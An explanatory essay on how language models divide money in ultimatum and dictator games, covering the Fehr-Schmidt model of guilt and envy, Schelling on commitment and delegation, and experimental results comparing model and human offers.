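# How language models split money in ultimatum and dictator games, and whether fairness weakens or strengthens them as bargainers

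## The two games, how people play them, and how a model is made to play

Economists use two experiments, the ultimatum game and the dictator game, to study how people divide money. In both, one player proposes how to split a fixed sum. The other player can refuse the split in the ultimatum game, which leaves both with nothing, but has no say in the dictator game. Researchers have recently had large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play both games, and many of the models split the money close to evenly. It is an open question whether this habit weakens or strengthens a model that bargains on someone's behalf. Opponents who want only money might exploit the model, or they might have to take its refusals seriously.

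### The rules, and what pure self-interest predicts

Suppose two players have 100 dollars to split in whole dollars. In the dictator game, the first player, called the dictator, chooses the split, and that choice is final. A dictator who cares only about money keeps all 100 dollars.

The ultimatum game adds one move. The proposer names a division, and the responder either accepts it, so that both collect what the proposer named, or refuses it, so that both go home with nothing. To work out how two purely self-interested players would behave, economists use backward induction: they start from the last decision and reason towards the first. The last decision belongs to the responder. With 1 dollar on offer, the responder chooses between 1 dollar and nothing, and takes the dollar. The same goes for 2 dollars, or 30, so this responder accepts every positive offer. A proposer who foresees as much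 has no reason to offer 2 dollars where 1 will do, and the prediction is a split of 99 to 1. (An offer of zero leaves the responder indifferent, so the theory allows either answer to it.)

Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than thirty years of ultimatum bargaining experiments*, write the game in symbols. The proposer divides a sum *p* into *x* for the proposer and *y* for the responder, with *x* + *y* = *p*. The responder then chooses δ = 1 (accept) or δ = 0 (refuse), and the two players earn δ*x* and δ*y*. Every possible division of the money, not just 99 to 1, can be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing course alone. If the responder plans to accept 40 dollars or more and refuse anything less, the proposer's best reply is to offer exactly 40. The responder loses nothing by having this plan, because the occasion to refuse never arises. The same reasoning works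 for any other amount.

Backward induction rules out these other equilibria by requiring subgame perfection, which means that the responder's plan must be a best response to every possible offer, including offers that are never made. A responder who only wants to maximise money would accept an offer of 10 dollars, so the threat to refuse it is not credible. If the responder really would refuse, the argument for the 99-to-1 split fails. Much of the dispute about language models is over which kind of responder they are.

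### What people do instead

People offer far more than 1% of the money. In the first ultimatum experiment, published by Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze in 1982, proposers offered 36.7% on average, and later work has changed that figure only a little. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found a mean offer of 40.4%, with responders refusing 16.2% of offers. Single studies can be far from that mean. The paper's examples include average offers of 26% from 21 participants in Peru and 51% from 11 participants in Japan, though both samples are tiny.

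Half is the most common offer, which Güth and Kocher call an extremely robust result. Responders almost always accept offers of 40 to 50%. They accept less often as the offer shrinks, and acceptance falls quickly towards zero for offers below 20%. A few people refuse offers of more than half.

With such responders, even a proposer who cares only about their own earnings has reason to make a large offer. If everyone accepts 40%, a proposer with $100 who offers that much keeps $60. An offer of 20% would leave the proposer $80 if accepted, so it earns more on average only if more than three in four responders accept it (0.75 × $80 = $60). Güth and Kocher report that, at the refusal rates observed in experiments, the proposer earns most by offering either half or about 40%.

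In the dictator game, the recipient cannot reject the split. People give less than in the ultimatum game, though most still give more than theory predicts. The standard figures come from a 2011 meta-study by Christoph Engel, in which dictators gave away about 28% of the money on average and 36% gave nothing.

### What happens when the money is serious

Most of these experiments divide about 10 dollars, so refusing an offer of 1 dollar costs a responder little. *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues, 2011) tested larger stakes in villages in Northeast India, where a research budget goes much further. The 916 participants played for 20, 200, 2,000 or 20,000 rupees, roughly 0.41 to 410 dollars at the time. The largest sum was worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. As the stakes rose, proposers offered a smaller share of the total (though more rupees), and responders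 refused less often when offered the same percentage. At 20,000 rupees, responders almost never refused.

Proposers rarely make very low offers unprompted, so the experimenters behind those results wrote instructions that encouraged them. According to *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games* (Karagözoğlu and Urhan, 2016), the instructions explained to proposers the reasoning behind offering almost nothing. The nudge worked, and 88% of the offers were below 30%. This is a sensible way to study refusals, since it produces enough low offers for people to respond to, but it gives a skewed picture of how people normally propose. That affects how language models are judged, because *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) uses these villagers as its human benchmark. A model that offers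 35% is generous by the villagers' standard and a little stingy by the usual one of 40%. The comparison within that study is fair, however, because the models were given the original wording, including the nudge.

The effect of stakes on offers is also less certain than the Indian experiment suggests. Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019), in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*, combined 31 studies with 3,233 participants, all playing for real money. Ultimatum offers differed by only 0.02 standard deviations between low and high stakes, which is almost zero, while dictator gifts fell by 0.14 standard deviations as the sum grew, a small drop. One plausible reason for the difference is that, with more at stake, giving away the same share costs a proposer more, which pushes offers down, but a refusal also loses the proposer more, which pushes them up. Only the first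 pressure applies to a dictator, whose gift can't be refused.

The effect on refusals has more support. In an experiment by Robert Slonim and Alvin Roth in Slovakia, summarised in Karagözoğlu and Urhan's survey, responders refused 17.1% of offers when the sum was worth 2.5 hours' wages, 12.1% at 12.5 hours and 8.8% at 62.5 hours. In another study from the survey, Paul Straub and Keith Murnighan asked people for their minimum acceptable offer, the smallest share they would take. The average answer was 20% for sums between 10 and 100 dollars, 16.6% for an imaginary 1,000 dollars and 10.5% for an imaginary million. People who gave an answer like the last one were still saying they would turn down 100,000 dollars, though they might not do so if the money were real.

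### Telling fear of refusal from generosity

A proposer in the ultimatum game may want the other player to have a decent share, may fear a refusal, or both. In the dictator game the other player can't refuse, so the difference between what a player offers in the ultimatum game and gives in the dictator game is a rough measure of how much fear of refusal raises the offer. If someone gives 25% as a dictator and offers 42% as a proposer, then by this measure fear of refusal adds 17 percentage points.

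Robert Forsythe and colleagues made this comparison in 1994. With 10 dollars to divide, 75% of their ultimatum proposers offered half, according to Karagözoğlu and Urhan, while only 21% of their dictators gave half or more and another 21% gave nothing. Fairness alone cannot explain a gap that size. A later meta-analysis, *Social preferences across different populations*, combined 96 ultimatum results and 144 dictator results and estimated mean offers of 42.58% and 30.6%, a gap of 12 points. Its term for the extra amount is a "strategic gift". The predicted gap varies with economic development, from 6 points at the bottom of the meta-analysis's scale, too small to distinguish from zero, to almost 18 at the top. Nearly all of this variation comes from the dictator game, where people in poorer countries give much more.

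The measure reveals little about players who give half as dictators, as many language models do. A proposer needs to offer more than they would give as a dictator only if that amount might fall short of the responder's minimum. Half already meets nearly every responder's minimum, so these players have no reason to go higher in the ultimatum game. Offers of 50% in both games could therefore come from a player who thought hard about refusal or from one who never considered it. A negative gap, where a player offers less when the other side can refuse than when it cannot, is more informative because it is hard to think of a sensible motive for it. Polachek and colleagues use this as their test of whether a model grasps the strategic difference between the games.

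The gap also concerns only what players offer as proposers, so experimenters have to measure separately which offers they would refuse as responders.

### How researchers put the games to a model

A model receives the whole experiment as text, usually in two parts. The system prompt gives standing instructions about how the model should behave and is typically written by whoever deploys it. The user prompt is the message the model replies to, and here it contains the rules of the game and the sum to be split. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) used "You are a helpful assistant." as their default system prompt and asked the model, in the user prompt, to divide 10 dollars with another participant. They then tried other system prompts, including longer ones associated with commercial chatbots, to see how much the answer changed. In *How Does AI Distribute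 the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) used the system prompt to make the model reply with a rationale, an amount to keep and an amount to hand over. They discarded replies in which the two amounts did not add up to the total.

Each run starts from a fresh context that contains no text from earlier runs. Otherwise, the model could settle into a pattern or react to its own past offers. The experimenters repeat the same question many times because a model picks each piece of text partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Polachek and colleagues left it at each model's default and asked every question 150 times. With two games, two levels of starting wealth and five sums of money, this came to 3,000 answers per model. Araujo and Uhlig began with 100 repetitions, saw little variation, and reduced the number to 50.

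Collecting 150 answers from a model is more like asking one person the same question 150 times, wiping their memory in between, than like asking 150 people. More repetitions give a more precise estimate of how the model responds to one wording, but they don't show whether a different wording would change the result. To guard against this, Einwiller and colleagues write ten neutral versions of the instructions and run each ten times, which seems better than running one version a hundred times.

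An experimenter can test a model as a responder by making it a specific offer to accept or refuse, or by asking for its minimum acceptable offer before any proposal arrives. A stated minimum gives more information per answer, but it assumes that a player who accepts 30% would also accept 40% and 60%, which is not true of everybody. Asking for a minimum also changes how people behave. Across human studies, Oosterbeek and colleagues found that responders were less willing to accept an offer when they had to commit to a cutoff in advance, and that proposers offered more in those studies. A model's stated minimum could well differ from its actual decisions too, so it matters which of them a study measured.

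Nobody pays the model. The sums are words in a prompt, whereas the meta-analyses behind the human averages for ultimatum offers excluded experiments with imaginary money. Evidence on how imaginary money affects people's play is mixed. Forsythe and colleagues found that proposers behaved more fairly when the money was hypothetical. Lisa Cameron, in Indonesia, found no significant difference in offers, but her responders seemed more willing to refuse low ones when the money was hypothetical, which makes sense because refusing then costs them nothing. Some of the gap between models and people may therefore come from the imaginary money, and it might shrink if the people were also dividing imaginary money.

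Prompts also differ in whose money it is. In some, the model plays for itself, and in others it bargains for a principal, which is a person or firm. Araujo and Uhlig wrote four versions of the proposer's prompt, in which the model either decides for itself or advises a human, and the responder is either a human or another AI.

The models in these experiments differ in how they were trained. A base model has learned only to predict text, from a very large body of human writing. Post-training turns it into an assistant, often labeled an "instruct" model, partly by using human ratings of its answers to make it give more of the kinds of answers people rate highly. Most of the models in these experiments have had post-training, so it is hard to tell whether an even split comes from the human writing or from the later training. A reasoning model has been further trained to write out a long chain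 of thought before it answers. One example is DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Experimenters can read its chain of thought to see the calculation that precedes an offer.

Some researchers add a persona prompt, which tells the model to act as a certain kind of player, such as a greedy or fair one, or as a person of a given age and temperament. This is a reasonable way to simulate human subjects but a poor way to find out what a model does without such instructions, since a model that keeps 90% after being told to be greedy has mostly shown that it follows instructions. Araujo and Uhlig leave personas out for that reason, and Einwiller and colleagues object that such roles differ greatly from how people ordinarily use these systems. Polachek and colleagues move slightly towards a persona in one version of their ultimatum prompt, which adds a single sentence telling the model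 to decide as a human would.

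## When a taste for fairness costs a bargainer and when it pays

Guilt, the dislike of getting more than the other player, leads players to make generous offers, while envy, the dislike of getting less, leads them to refuse low ones. Both cost the player money at the moment of choice, but an envious player can earn it back if proposers expect a refusal and offer more to avoid it. Whether a taste for fairness helps a bargainer depends on how strong each dislike is and on what the other player knows.

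### Guilt and envy in one formula

The usual way to put numbers on these dislikes dates from 1999, when Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, wrote the value of a split to a player as

value = own money − envy × shortfall − guilt × advantage

The shortfall is how much less the player gets than the other player, and the advantage is how much more, so at least one of them is always zero. Envy is the displeasure, in dollars, caused by each dollar of shortfall, and guilt is the displeasure caused by each dollar of advantage. Suppose two players split 100 dollars 70 to 30, a gap of 40. If the richer player has guilt of 0.4, the split is worth 70 − 0.4 × 40 = 54 dollars to that player. If the poorer player has envy of 0.5, it is worth 30 − 0.5 × 40 = 10 dollars. For a language model, envy and guilt describe a pattern of choices and needn't correspond to any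 feeling.

Now take a dictator with a pie of size 1 who gives away a share *s*, up to half. The dictator keeps 1 − *s* and is ahead by 1 − 2*s*, so the split is worth

(1 − *s*) − guilt × (1 − 2*s*) = (1 − guilt) + (2 × guilt − 1) × *s*

If guilt is above 0.5, the number multiplying *s* is positive, so the dictator gains from every increase in the gift until it reaches half. Below 0.5 the number is negative and the dictator keeps everything. The cutoff is 0.5 because each dollar given away leaves the dictator with one dollar less and the other player with one more, which narrows the gap by two dollars. At a guilt of 0.5 per dollar of gap, the reduction in guilt exactly offsets the dollar lost. Nobody gives more than half, since that would leave the dictator with less money than the other player.

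People are less extreme than the formula predicts. In the 1994 experiment by Forsythe and colleagues, roughly 60% of dictators gave between nothing and half, which the formula allows only if a dictator's guilt is exactly 0.5. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge this problem and suggest letting each extra dollar of advantage hurt more than the one before. A dictator then gives until the remaining gap is tolerable, so a gift of 30% becomes possible.

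A responder who refuses gets nothing and leaves the proposer with nothing, so there is no gap and the outcome is worth 0. Accepting a share *s* below half is worth *s* − envy × (1 − 2*s*), because the responder ends up behind by 1 − 2*s*. The responder refuses when this is negative, which happens when

*s* < envy / (1 + 2 × envy)

With envy of 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.5/2, so the responder refuses anything below 25%. Envy of 1 gives a minimum acceptable offer of 33.3%, and envy of 4 gives 44.4%. The minimum gets closer to half as envy grows but never reaches it. The responder accepts any offer of half or more if guilt is below 1, so the formula doesn't explain why a few people turn down more than half.

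To fit the results of human ultimatum games, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30% of people have no envy, 30% have envy of 0.5, 30% have envy of 1 and 10% have envy of 4. A selfish proposer who has 100 dollars and meets a random member of this population does best by offering a third. Nine in ten responders accept that offer, so the proposer earns about 60 dollars on average. Offering 25 dollars would earn the proposer only 45 on average, because four in ten refuse, and offering 44.4 dollars, which everyone accepts, would earn 55.6. Responders with no envy are also offered a third, because the proposer can't tell who they are, so they benefit from other people's readiness to refuse.

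### Generous players who accept anything

The amount a dictator gives depends on guilt, not envy, while the smallest offer a responder will accept depends on envy, not guilt. A player with guilt of 0.6 and no envy would give away half as a dictator but accept $1 out of $100 as a responder. An even split in the dictator game is therefore no evidence that the same player would reject anything less as a responder.

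Fehr and Schmidt exclude this player by assuming that guilt never exceeds envy. Then anyone with enough guilt to give half also has enough envy to refuse offers below 25%, so generous players would also be tough ones. They base the assumption on a 1989 study by George Loewenstein, Leigh Thompson and Max Bazerman, in which people ranked outcomes for themselves and someone else. Participants strongly disliked getting less than the other person, and many also disliked getting more, though not as much. This is a finding about people, and neither derivation depends on it. There is no obvious reason why post-training would produce the same ordering in a language model, so researchers have to estimate guilt and envy separately for each model, as some have done.

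Envy is the usual name for what makes someone refuse a bad offer, though many people would say they refuse on principle. In *Social preferences or moral concerns*, Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025) examine whether principle alone could explain these refusals. The principle they consider is universalizing, or asking what would happen if everyone acted as you do. They add a moral weight between 0 and 1 to the Fehr-Schmidt formula. The larger the weight, the more the player cares about what they would earn against someone using their own strategy, and the less about what they actually earn. The player chooses an offer and the minimum they would accept before learning which role they will have.

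In this theory, a player with no envy accepts every positive offer, however large the moral weight (except at the extreme of 1, where the player is indifferent to actual earnings). The moral weight does raise the player's own offers. But refusing low offers does nothing to improve the imagined game against a copy of oneself, in which both players already make the higher offer. Once there is some envy, the moral weight raises the minimum as well, because a player who cares less about actual earnings gives up less by refusing. In the simplest case, where every dollar is worth the same, the minimum becomes

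envy / (1 − moral weight + 2 × envy)

as long as the player's own offer is at least that high. With envy of 0.5, a moral weight of 0.4 moves the minimum from 25% to about 31%. With envy of 0, it stays at 0.

The claim that envy is necessary applies only to the motives in the formula, which leaves out reciprocity, the wish to repay unkindness with unkindness. Still, the result is a useful warning that a language model can learn many moral principles about sharing, and make generous offers because of them, without being disposed to turn down a bad deal.

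Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe also fitted their formula to the choices of 96 people from an earlier experiment at Tilburg University and sorted them into three types. By these estimates, 29% would give away nearly 40% in a dictator game and refuse some low offers, 38% would give nothing and also refuse some, and 33% would give about 10% and accept anything. The predicted amounts are not very reliable. The average predicted minimum acceptable offer is only about 3% of the sum, compared with 33% in another experiment that the paper cites, partly because 81% of the Tilburg participants accepted even an 85-15 split. I would trust the pattern more, because it matches earlier evidence that high minimums are most common among people who give half and people who give nothing.

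### How refusing can earn money

Refusing an offer in the ultimatum game earns the responder nothing at the time. Because the offer comes first, being willing to refuse can earn the responder money only if the proposer expects a refusal and offers more to avoid it. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956; reprinted as chapter 2 of *The Strategy of Conflict*, 1960) is the classic account of how this works. Its central claim is that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself."

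Schelling describes a buyer who values a house at 20,000 dollars and wants to pay 16,000. Announcing a limit of 16,000 achieves little, because the seller knows the buyer would pay more rather than lose the house. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits 5,000 dollars if he pays more than 16,000. A price of 17,000 would now cost him 22,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he would refuse to pay it. Once he shows the seller the bet, the seller can only take 16,000 or lose the sale.

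This is commitment, and Schelling describes how it can fail. If the seller doesn't know about the bet, the buyer gains nothing by giving up his flexibility. The seller might also pay the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. If both sides commit to incompatible prices, there is no sale. The other side must also know that a bargainer is obstinate before it makes its move, so a proposer must know this about the responder before naming a division.

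He argues that a convincing commitment usually rests on a principle, because a bare number invites haggling. A union that insists on 2.07½ dollars an hour will struggle to explain why it wouldn't take 2.02¼, but it can hold to a principle, such as profit sharing, that happens to produce the figure. "Equal shares" is such a principle, so a responder who insists on half may be easier to believe than one who insists on 27%. He also discusses what he calls casuistry, the art of arguing an opponent out of a commitment. A bargainer can try to show that the opponent has misread the principle, or that its terms are ambiguous. "Fair" is ambiguous, so a proposer who did all the work, or who is much poorer, can argue that the responder's fair share is 10%.

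In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) studied what people do when they can make credible commitments before an ultimatum game. Responders exploited the opportunity, but less than theory predicts.

### Emotions and evolution

Most responders have no third party to bet with. Schelling noted that a person might instead pretend to be so vengeful that they would carry out a threat even if it hurt them, and that this works best for people who really are vengeful. The economist Robert Frank developed the idea in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), arguing that an emotion can benefit the person who has it if other people recognise it and change how they act. A responder who would angrily turn down 10 dollars gets a better offer from a proposer who expects that anger.

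In 1992 Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari turned this into a theory of where such tastes come from. In it, players act rationally on whatever tastes they have, but tastes spread according to the money they bring in, regardless of any satisfaction from revenge. They assumed that players can recognise each other's tastes, so proposers offer a fair split to responders who would refuse anything less and a poor one to everyone else. Responders who are ready to refuse therefore earn more, and their taste spreads.

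The result depends largely on that assumption, which Huck and Oechssler (1998) drop in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*. In their model, proposers can offer either half or a tiny amount. Some responders accept both, while vengeful ones refuse the tiny amount. Everyone plays everyone else in both roles. Proposers know how many vengeful players there are but not who they are.

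Vengeful players can still earn more than players who accept everything. Suppose that all proposers make the tiny offer. A vengeful player loses a little each time they refuse it, but a proposer who meets a vengeful responder loses nearly the whole pie. Because vengeful players never propose to themselves, they each face one fewer vengeful responder than the players who accept everything. In a small group, that one extra successful proposal is worth more than all the tiny offers they refuse.

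Huck and Oechssler show that the advantage exists when the group has fewer members than the total sum divided by the low offer. If players divide 100 dollars, the group must have fewer than 100 members when the low offer is 1 dollar, fewer than 10 when it is 10 dollars, and fewer than 4 when it is 25 dollars. Below the limit, vengeful players multiply until low offers are no longer profitable, and nearly everyone proposes an even split, entirely out of fear of refusal rather than guilt.

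In larger groups this advantage disappears. In a more general 2007 analysis by Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, evolution favours plain self-interest when players meet at random and cannot see each other's tastes. A taste for refusing then only loses the responder money, because the offer doesn't depend on it.

These theories mostly concern the ultimatum game, but a player's tastes also matter in games where nobody can refuse. In *Reciprocity*, Berninghaus, Korth and Napel (2007) model players who meet in both ultimatum and dictator games and must have the same tastes in both. The players evolve a strong taste for reciprocity but little concern for equality as such. If a player can't have one taste without the other, how much of each survives depends on how often each game is played. The same would apply to a language model if post-training produced generosity and firmness together.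 A model with both traits would do better in settings where it can refuse and worse in settings where it only hands out money.

### One responder and three proposers

Suppose a proposer who cares only about money is splitting 100 dollars with a responder whose envy is 0.5, which makes the responder refuse anything below 25 dollars. The same proposer would give a responder with no envy 1 dollar and keep 99.

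If the proposer knows about the minimum, its best offer is exactly 25 dollars. The responder accepts, and the proposer keeps 75. The responder gets 24 dollars more than it would without envy, and it doesn't have to refuse any offer.

If the proposer doesn't know that the responder is envious and assumes they will take anything, the proposer offers 1 dollar. The responder refuses and both get nothing. The responder's envy has cost them 1 dollar, and the proposer has lost the 75 dollars they would have kept by offering 25.

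The proposer doesn't have to be certain of the responder's minimum, however. Suppose the proposer thinks there is a probability *p* that the responder will reject anything below 25 dollars, and that otherwise the responder will accept any offer. An offer of 25 dollars earns the proposer 75 for sure, while an offer of 1 dollar earns 99 × (1 − *p*) on average. The larger offer is better once *p* exceeds 24/99, or about 24%.

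Finally, suppose that the proposer knows the responder's minimum and can talk to the responder before making an offer. The proposer argues that earning the money took a lot of work, and the responder comes to see 10 dollars as fair. The proposer offers 10 dollars, the responder accepts, and the proposer keeps 90. Persuasion has moved 15 dollars from the responder to the proposer. If the proposer could talk the minimum down to 1 dollar, the responder would earn no more than someone with no envy.

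Guilt has no comparable benefit in these games. A proposer with guilt above 0.5 offers 50 dollars and keeps 50, even when the responder would have accepted 1 dollar. The table shows the total each of four kinds of player earns by playing once in each role against a purely self-interested opponent. In the table, a player with envy refuses any offer below 25 dollars, and a player with guilt offers half.

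| Player | As proposer | As responder, opponent knows the minimum | As responder, opponent expects no refusal | Total if the opponent knows | Total if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guilt, no envy | 99 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Envy only | 99 | 25 | 0 | 124 | 99 |
| Guilt only | 50 | 1 | 1 | 51 | 51 |
| Guilt and envy | 50 | 25 | 0 | 75 | 50 |

Against this opponent, guilt costs a player 49 dollars and envy earns at most 24, so a player with both does worse than a selfish one even when the opponent is fully informed. Guilt costs less against responders who would refuse low offers, because a selfish proposer would also have to offer them more. Against a responder known to refuse anything below 40 dollars, guilt costs only 10.

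### Bargaining through someone else

A language model that bargains for a principal is in a similar position to the human agents Schelling described. He saw two ways an agent can strengthen a principal's commitment. The principal can give the agent instructions that the agent cannot change and let the other side see them, or choose an agent with different incentives. An insurance company, for example, can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a private driver can, because it has a reputation to protect in future cases. Schelling also noted that an agent can weaken a bargainer if its rewards depend more on reaching an agreement than on the terms. An assistant that post-training has made agreeable might well resemble such an agent.

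Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, tested delegation in an ultimatum game with human players. Proposers got a larger share when they used a delegate, whether delegation was compulsory or optional. Commitment can't explain this, since proposers didn't use the delegate to commit to anything. Responders may blame the proposer less for a low offer that someone else makes, or may be reluctant to punish the delegate, but the result alone doesn't show whether either explanation is right.

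Delegation reduced the responder's share when the proposer could not observe that the responder had delegated, because people perceived the delegate as more willing to accept tough offers. This is discouraging for anyone who sends a model to respond on their behalf, since the offer depends on how firm the proposer thinks the delegate is, and a secret instruction to be firm doesn't change that. A principal might write "refuse anything below 25%" in the system prompt, but the other side normally can't read it, and a model that announces such a rule could be bluffing.

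*Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) describes situations in which commitment through a delegate helps even though the other side can't observe it. Whether it helps depends on whether the delegate is given incentives or instructions, whether the game might be repeated, and how likely the other side is to find out. Repetition seems especially relevant to language models. Many principals may use the same model, so an opponent who has bargained with it before, or has run it a few hundred times in private, can get a good idea of which offers it refuses, which is much harder to do with an individual human responder.

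### What a language model would have to do

When a model responds to offers, it gains from a taste for fairness only if three conditions all hold. Experimenters can test each one.

- The model refuses low offers. The test is to make it specific offers, from 1% to 50%, and count the refusals.
- The opponent expects the model to refuse. The test is whether opponents offer it more than they offer a responder who takes anything. If they don't, the model's refusals leave both sides with nothing.
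- Pressure does not change what the model refuses. The test is to let the proposer argue, plead, redefine what is fair or repeat the same offer before the model decides, and then see whether its minimum has moved. If it has, the opponent keeps the difference.

An opponent may also expect a model to refuse low offers when it would in fact accept anything. That model collects the same 25 dollars as one that really would refuse, but only until an opponent tests it with an offer of 1 dollar.

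## What models offer

Language models have offered anywhere from nothing to more than 90% of the money. In the dictator game, many split it evenly. A typical ultimatum offer is hard to name, because the same model may offer a fifth of the money when it advises a person and nearly all of it when it plays for itself.

### Early experiments

Researchers first gave these games to language models to find out whether the models could stand in for human subjects. John Horton, in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), ran four experiments from behavioural and labour economics on models and got results similar to people's. Philip Brookins and Jason DeBacker compared GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, with people in the dictator game and found that it favoured fairness more than they did. In 2024, Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues used a larger set of games and found that where ChatGPT's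 choices differed from most people's, they tended to be more altruistic.

A model can split money evenly without a concern for fairness. Dodivers and Rafaï (2025), in *Uncovering the Fairness of AI*, interpret GPT-3.5's even splits as a focal point, meaning an answer that stands out as obvious. They find that the later GPT-4o behaves differently.

In *GPT in Game Theory Experiments*, Guo (2023) had copies of GPT-4 play five rounds of the ultimatum game against each other, with 100 dollars to divide in each round. The system prompt told every player to pretend to be a human who maximises payoffs and thinks strategically, and then added either "fairness concern" or "selfishness". Proposers with the fairness prompt offered 39 to 40% on average, and those with the selfishness prompt offered 29 to 31%, about 10 percentage points less. Even the selfish proposers' offers were far above the 1% that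 theory predicts.

Guo's proposers also adjusted their offers based on the previous round. After an acceptance, the selfish ones cut their next offer by $3 to $4 and the fair ones by $1 or $2. After a refusal, both kinds raised it by $4 to $8. A proposer trying to find the lowest offer the responder will accept would do much the same. Most later experiments have only one round, so the model has to guess how the responder will react.

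### Dictators who give half or more

Einwiller and colleagues ran the dictator game on eight models from eight companies, mostly small or cheap ones such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3 Haiku. They changed one element of their default prompts at a time, trying eight system prompts, eight amounts (some with 20 decimal places) and eight units, including several currencies, litres of water and kilograms of rice. Each model answered in its own words, then converted its answer into two numbers, the share it kept and the share it gave away. After they dropped refusals and unusable answers, up to 100 results remained for each model in each condition.

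Most models typically offered an even split, whatever the system prompt, amount or unit. When they didn't, they usually gave away more than half. Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 70B often gave away most of the money, whereas human dictators keep more than two-thirds on average. The exception was Qwen 2.5 7B, a small Chinese model, which favoured itself more often than the others did.

The formula for guilt and envy rules out a gift of more than half, so guilt can't explain one. Einwiller and colleagues mention several other possible causes, including that a model may have no self-interest at all. This is plausible, since a model loses nothing by giving away imaginary dollars. The prompt's wording may also contribute, because a model asked to "decide how to distribute" a sum could easily take that as a request to give it away.

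The system prompt changed some models' offers considerably. Short prompts such as "You are an assistant." had little effect, except on Mixtral. Some of the long prompts associated with commercial chatbots had more. The DeepSeek and Grok prompts made Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini clearly more generous, while Claude's had no significant effect on any model. The paper contradicts itself about Llama, listing it both among the models that became more generous and among those that barely changed. A company that deploys a model with a long system prompt may therefore change how the model divides money, even if the prompt doesn't mention money.

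Gemini was also sensitive to small changes in the question. It gave away a larger share when the amount was larger, whereas people tend to give a smaller one. It was far more generous with "BTC" than with "Bitcoin", although both names mean the same currency and the choice of name should not affect a preference about how to divide money. But DeepSeek's V3 model and Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to an even split when the researchers varied the amount, the unit and the wording of the request.

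### Proposers who know whom they face

Araujo and Uhlig tested six models as proposers in the ultimatum game, with 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 dollars to divide. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and it faced either a person or another AI. The table shows each model's average offer across these conditions, and how much the offer changed each time the sum grew tenfold. A number followed by B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the numbers set during training.

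| Model | Average offer | Change per tenfold rise in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | none detectable |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | +5.7 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 33.1% | −5.1 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | −9.3 points |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | −5.5 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | −13.2 points |

Four of the six models offered a smaller share when more money was at stake. Larney and colleagues found almost no such effect in their meta-analysis of people, so these models don't seem to be copying a strong human pattern.

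The averages can mislead. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, offered 44.1% on average, which is close to the human average, but it rarely behaved like a typical human proposer. Araujo and Uhlig estimate that, with 10 dollars at stake and the same rules, it offered about 92% when it played against another AI for its own money and about 20% when it advised a person playing for theirs.

DeepSeek-R1 32B, a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek's main reasoning model, followed a more sensible pattern. Araujo and Uhlig's regressions imply that it offered a human responder about half at every stake, both when it played for itself and when it advised someone. When it advised a person who faced an AI, it offered about 10%. When it played for itself against an AI, its offer fell from about 54% when the stake was $10 to about 6% when it was $10,000. Offering people more makes sense if they refuse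 low offers and AIs don't. But as a responder, this model said it would want more than 10% from a human proposer, so it seems to have misjudged how an AI like itself would respond.

GPT-5 mini, Mistral and the smaller Llama also offered more to people than to AIs. Google's Gemma did the opposite on average. When it advised a person, it recommended offering human responders close to nothing, but offering AI responders a larger share as the sum grew.

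Most of these models are small enough for Araujo and Uhlig to have run them on a laptop, and their size may explain some of the strange results. Gu (2026), in *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, repeated the experiment on five consumer chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and two versions of Gemini. All five offered between 30 and 47% on average, close to the human range, and none showed the extreme generosity or selfishness of the earlier models. They offered people between 4 and 25 percentage points more than they offered AIs. Gu credits later alignment training for the narrower range. The chatbots are probably also much larger than a 3B or 7B model, so the effect of training is hard to separate from that of size, though size alone would not explain the results for Llama 3.3 70B. Gu published these results in June 2026, and the companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

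### What an offer costs the proposer

To estimate how much money the proposers gave up, Araujo and Uhlig compared what each one would earn with the most it could have earned:

forgone share = (best possible payoff − expected payoff) / best possible payoff

The proposer's best possible payoff is the whole sum minus the responder's minimum acceptable offer. For human responders, the assumed minimum is 25%. For AI responders, it is the average minimum that the same model stated as responder. An offer below the minimum counts as refused, so the proposer earns nothing.

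A proposer with 100 dollars to divide with a person does best under these assumptions by offering 25 dollars and keeping 75. If it offers 50 dollars, it gives up 25 of the possible 75, or 33%. If it offers 90 dollars, it gives up 87%. If it offers 20 dollars, the person refuses and it gives up 100%.

A proposer can lose money by offering too little or too much. Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the models don't maximise their payoffs, and suggest that alignment training may have made them too accommodating. But some models offered too little. When GPT-5 mini advised a person playing against another person, it usually recommended offering just a few percent, and lost about 92% of the possible payoff. In the same situation, Gemma also made very low offers and lost 100%. Llama 3.3 70B lost 83%, mostly because its offers fell below the assumed minimum acceptable offer. Mistral lost 58%, mostly by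 offering too much. DeepSeek did best by offering about half, and lost 31%.

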